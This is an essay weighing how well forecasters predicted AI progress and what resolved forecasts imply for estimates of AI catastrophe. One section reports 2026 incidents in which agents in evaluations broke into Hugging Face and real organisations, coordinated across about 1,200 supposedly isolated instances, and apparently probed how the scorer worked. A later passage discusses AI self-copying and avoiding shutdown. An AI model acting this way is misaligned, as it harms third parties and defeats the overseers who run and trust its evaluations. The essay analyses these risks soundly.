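Once a forecast's deadline has passed, anyone can see in which direction it was wrong. Nobody will be able to check a forecast of human extinction this way, but many of the people who made such forecasts also predicted how fast AI would progress, and some of those predictions have now reached their deadlines.

The largest collection comes from the 2022 persuasion tournament, which ran from June to October and had 169 participants. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes about half of them as superforecasters and the rest as experts on particular threats, though published counts of the superforecasters range from 80 to about 100. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), one of the organisers describes four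 stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next the organisers merged the two kinds of team, and finally each team read the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their answers at every stage.

The median answers for the period up to 2100 were:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
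| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | almost the same |

Catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The experts were more pessimistic about some risks, but the two groups agreed on natural causes, where there is a long record to work from.

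About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute announcement who quotes the full report. So the tournament roughly compares a group that has many ties to the AI safety community with one that has few. Another reader notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual in other ways too.

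### Four surprises about AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. Three of them asked about AI's best score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). Another asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

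| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. One surprise would be weak evidence, since events with a 10% probability happen one time in ten, but four are harder to attribute to chance. If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' would imply about 1 in 500.

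But the outcomes weren't independent, because rapid improvement in language models contributed to all of them. If they had depended on it completely, the chance of all four happening would have equalled that of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. The results therefore favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of between 4 and 65.

Forecasts in earlier contests erred in the same direction. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters in a 2021 contest run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. Forecasters in a follow-up contest underestimated progress again, and AI experts underestimated it even more. Repeated misses in one direction are good evidence of a bias, at least in forecasts of benchmark progress.

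### Too much faith in climate technology

The participants who underestimated AI progress also overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount.

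In both fields, the experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The experts may have understood AI better, but specialists may also tend to expect a lot from technology in general, which would make their forecasts more accurate when a field moves fast and less accurate when it moves slowly.

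Across all resolved questions, experts forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. Individuals in both groups did not beat two simple rules: assuming nothing will change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, since many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, so their errors must have been at least partly independent, but both groups' forecasts about AI were still too low.

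### Accurate forecasters were no more or less worried

If the most accurate participants had given unusually high or low estimates of long-run risk, other people would have a reason to move their own estimates in the same direction. But the institute found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100, and none was statistically significant. A weak link could still exist, because with at most 169 people a correlation below about 0.15 is hard to tell from chance, and a score based on a few dozen questions is a noisy measure of skill.

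One likely reason for the missing link is that Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI differed from others only in their long-range forecasts. Their predictions about events up to 2025 were similar to other people's, so the outcomes of those events can't show much difference in accuracy.

This is a problem for defenders of the AI safety community, whose argument from early insight assumes that people who judged AI's progress well will also judge its dangers well. It is equally a problem for critics who cite the superforecasters' record as a reason to trust their low estimates of extinction risk.

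### Forecasts from inside the community

Some members of the AI safety community have forecast faster AI progress than occurred. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent, both in 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

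In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached only 74.5%. The leading company reached a $500 billion valuation in October, rather than in June as in the scenario. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion.

The grade depends on how one calculates it. A plain average over individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, so the group prefers to average within categories first. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete ran at 66% of the pace shown in the group's original graph, which contained an error. It ran at 104% of the pace in a central trajectory from the group's forecasting model. In a later reply on the website Second Thoughts, one of the graders said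 that a low grade for AI's contribution to research mostly reflected a revised estimate of where AI had started. The grader added that revenue had since moved further ahead of the scenario.

The group's expected dates moved later during 2025. They then moved slightly earlier, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Kokotajlo has also predicted some events too late. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his 2021 forecast had the United States restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI first beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. But he also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen.

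Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 model of AI timelines made a much larger error in the slow direction. According to a retrospective by Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the model assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, but the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 4 and the second by about 240. Cotra had said she was least sure of the model's assumption about algorithms.

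Single forecasts are easy to cherry-pick. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a larger group, 421 people who predicted developments during 2025. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. If worry made people exaggerate everything about AI, these forecasts should have been consistently too high:

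| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, 1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
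| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

They were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. They underestimated revenue by nearly half and overestimated public concern by a factor of three. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. (The rating is the company's own judgement, so this is weaker evidence about danger than it sounds.)

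These respondents volunteered for a survey about AI progress, and most had worked in AI for five years or less, so they may not be typical of the community. But their errors don't show a general tendency to exaggerate. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later.

The tournament's superforecasters, by contrast, had put advanced AI in 2060, 14 years later than the experts' median of 2046. That gap may have closed. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly questions a panel of experts and superforecasters about AI. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. Here AGI means AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. These dates aren't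 strictly comparable with those from 2022, because the people and definitions differ.

### From pace to danger

It is tempting to conclude that people who underestimated AI progress must also have underestimated the risk. Whether they did depends on what they thought would happen once powerful AI arrived. If only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, then:

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(powerful AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given powerful AI)

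The resolved forecasts mostly bear on the first factor, the probability that powerful AI arrives. Someone who put that factor at 50% and the second at 2% would estimate the risk at 1%. Learning that powerful AI is certain to arrive would raise the estimate to 2%, unless the same news also changed the second factor.

The tournament's organisers later asked superforecasters a question of this kind. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that their median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1% when they assumed AGI would arrive by 2070. That is an increase of 0.42 powers of ten, a little under half the distance to the AI experts' 3% on a logarithmic scale. So even if the superforecasters had been certain of progress this fast, their estimate would have been well below the experts'.

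Speed can also affect the second factor. If AI becomes powerful sooner, researchers have less time to learn how to control it, so people who think control is difficult will see more danger, though those who think it is easy have little reason to. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% in the year after the tournament, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. But when the organisers called back a few tournament participants in May 2023, most didn't want to change their forecasts.

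Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the less worried participants tended to give three reasons for their low estimates. They expected progress to slow down, they were more optimistic that researchers could align AI with human values, and they doubted that people would deploy systems known to be risky. The benchmark results are evidence against the first reason, so anyone who relied heavily on it should now give a higher estimate. The other two reasons concern control, and a mathematics score is almost irrelevant to them.

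### What the 2026 incidents confirm

Some evidence about control comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency.

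These incidents confirm that AI agents sometimes act outside the limits of a test, against real targets and in large numbers. This concern used to be mostly theoretical, and people who ruled it out were wrong. But the incidents don't show that a future system would try to kill or disempower humanity, or that it would succeed. There is also some evidence that people can catch such behaviour. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to the company's technical report. More capable agents might be harder to catch.

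How far such incidents should move an estimate depends on how much more likely they are in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. If they are twice as likely, the odds of catastrophe double, which raises an estimate of 1% to 2%, or one of 25% to 40%. To raise an estimate from 1% to 25%, the incidents would have to be 33 times as likely. That would be hard to defend, because careless testing and ordinary flaws in training could produce similar incidents in a world where people later bring AI under control.

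### Twenty-two forecasters and the questions for 2030

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for questions that could narrow the dispute before 2100. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, with both groups selected for their views. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts, whom the researchers had found through Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and the wider effective altruism community.

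The worried and sceptical groups spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking to each other. Over that time, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The definition of existential catastrophe covered extinction and a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why their forecasts stayed so far apart.

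The two groups hardly disagreed about whether powerful AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% probability, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Dividing each group's risk estimate by its probability gives a rough risk, if powerful AI arrives, of about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. If both groups were certain that such AI would exist by 2100, the gap between their risk estimates would therefore barely change.

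The worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar probabilities, 40% and 30%, to a broader set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon AI could overpower humanity after matching human abilities.

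The researchers asked which events by 2030 would change participants' minds most. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar body would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this a probability of about 1% and said that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. If it doesn't happen, their estimate should hardly move. A person's two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average out to the current one:

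0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *y* = 0.1%

This gives a *y* of about 0.09%. By the same rule, nobody can expect new evidence to raise their estimate on average, because that expectation would be a reason to raise it now. The incidents of July 2026 do not settle the METR question by themselves, since breaking into a company during a test is not the same as surviving an attempt at shutdown.

A negative answer would reassure the worried group, because AI would have improved for years without developing these abilities. They also said they would learn a lot from progress in alignment research and from whether major powers go to war, which could speed up military investment in AI. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and about demonstrations of AI systems harmfully seeking power. Progress on many ordinary capabilities mattered much less to either group. Rosenberg and colleagues expected one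 of their best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

The original tournament also has questions that resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will have underestimated progress again, but that would not show whether they underestimated the danger.

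Both groups in the smaller study also said they would learn a lot from whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a change of mind among people the participants trust would suggest that surprising new information had emerged.
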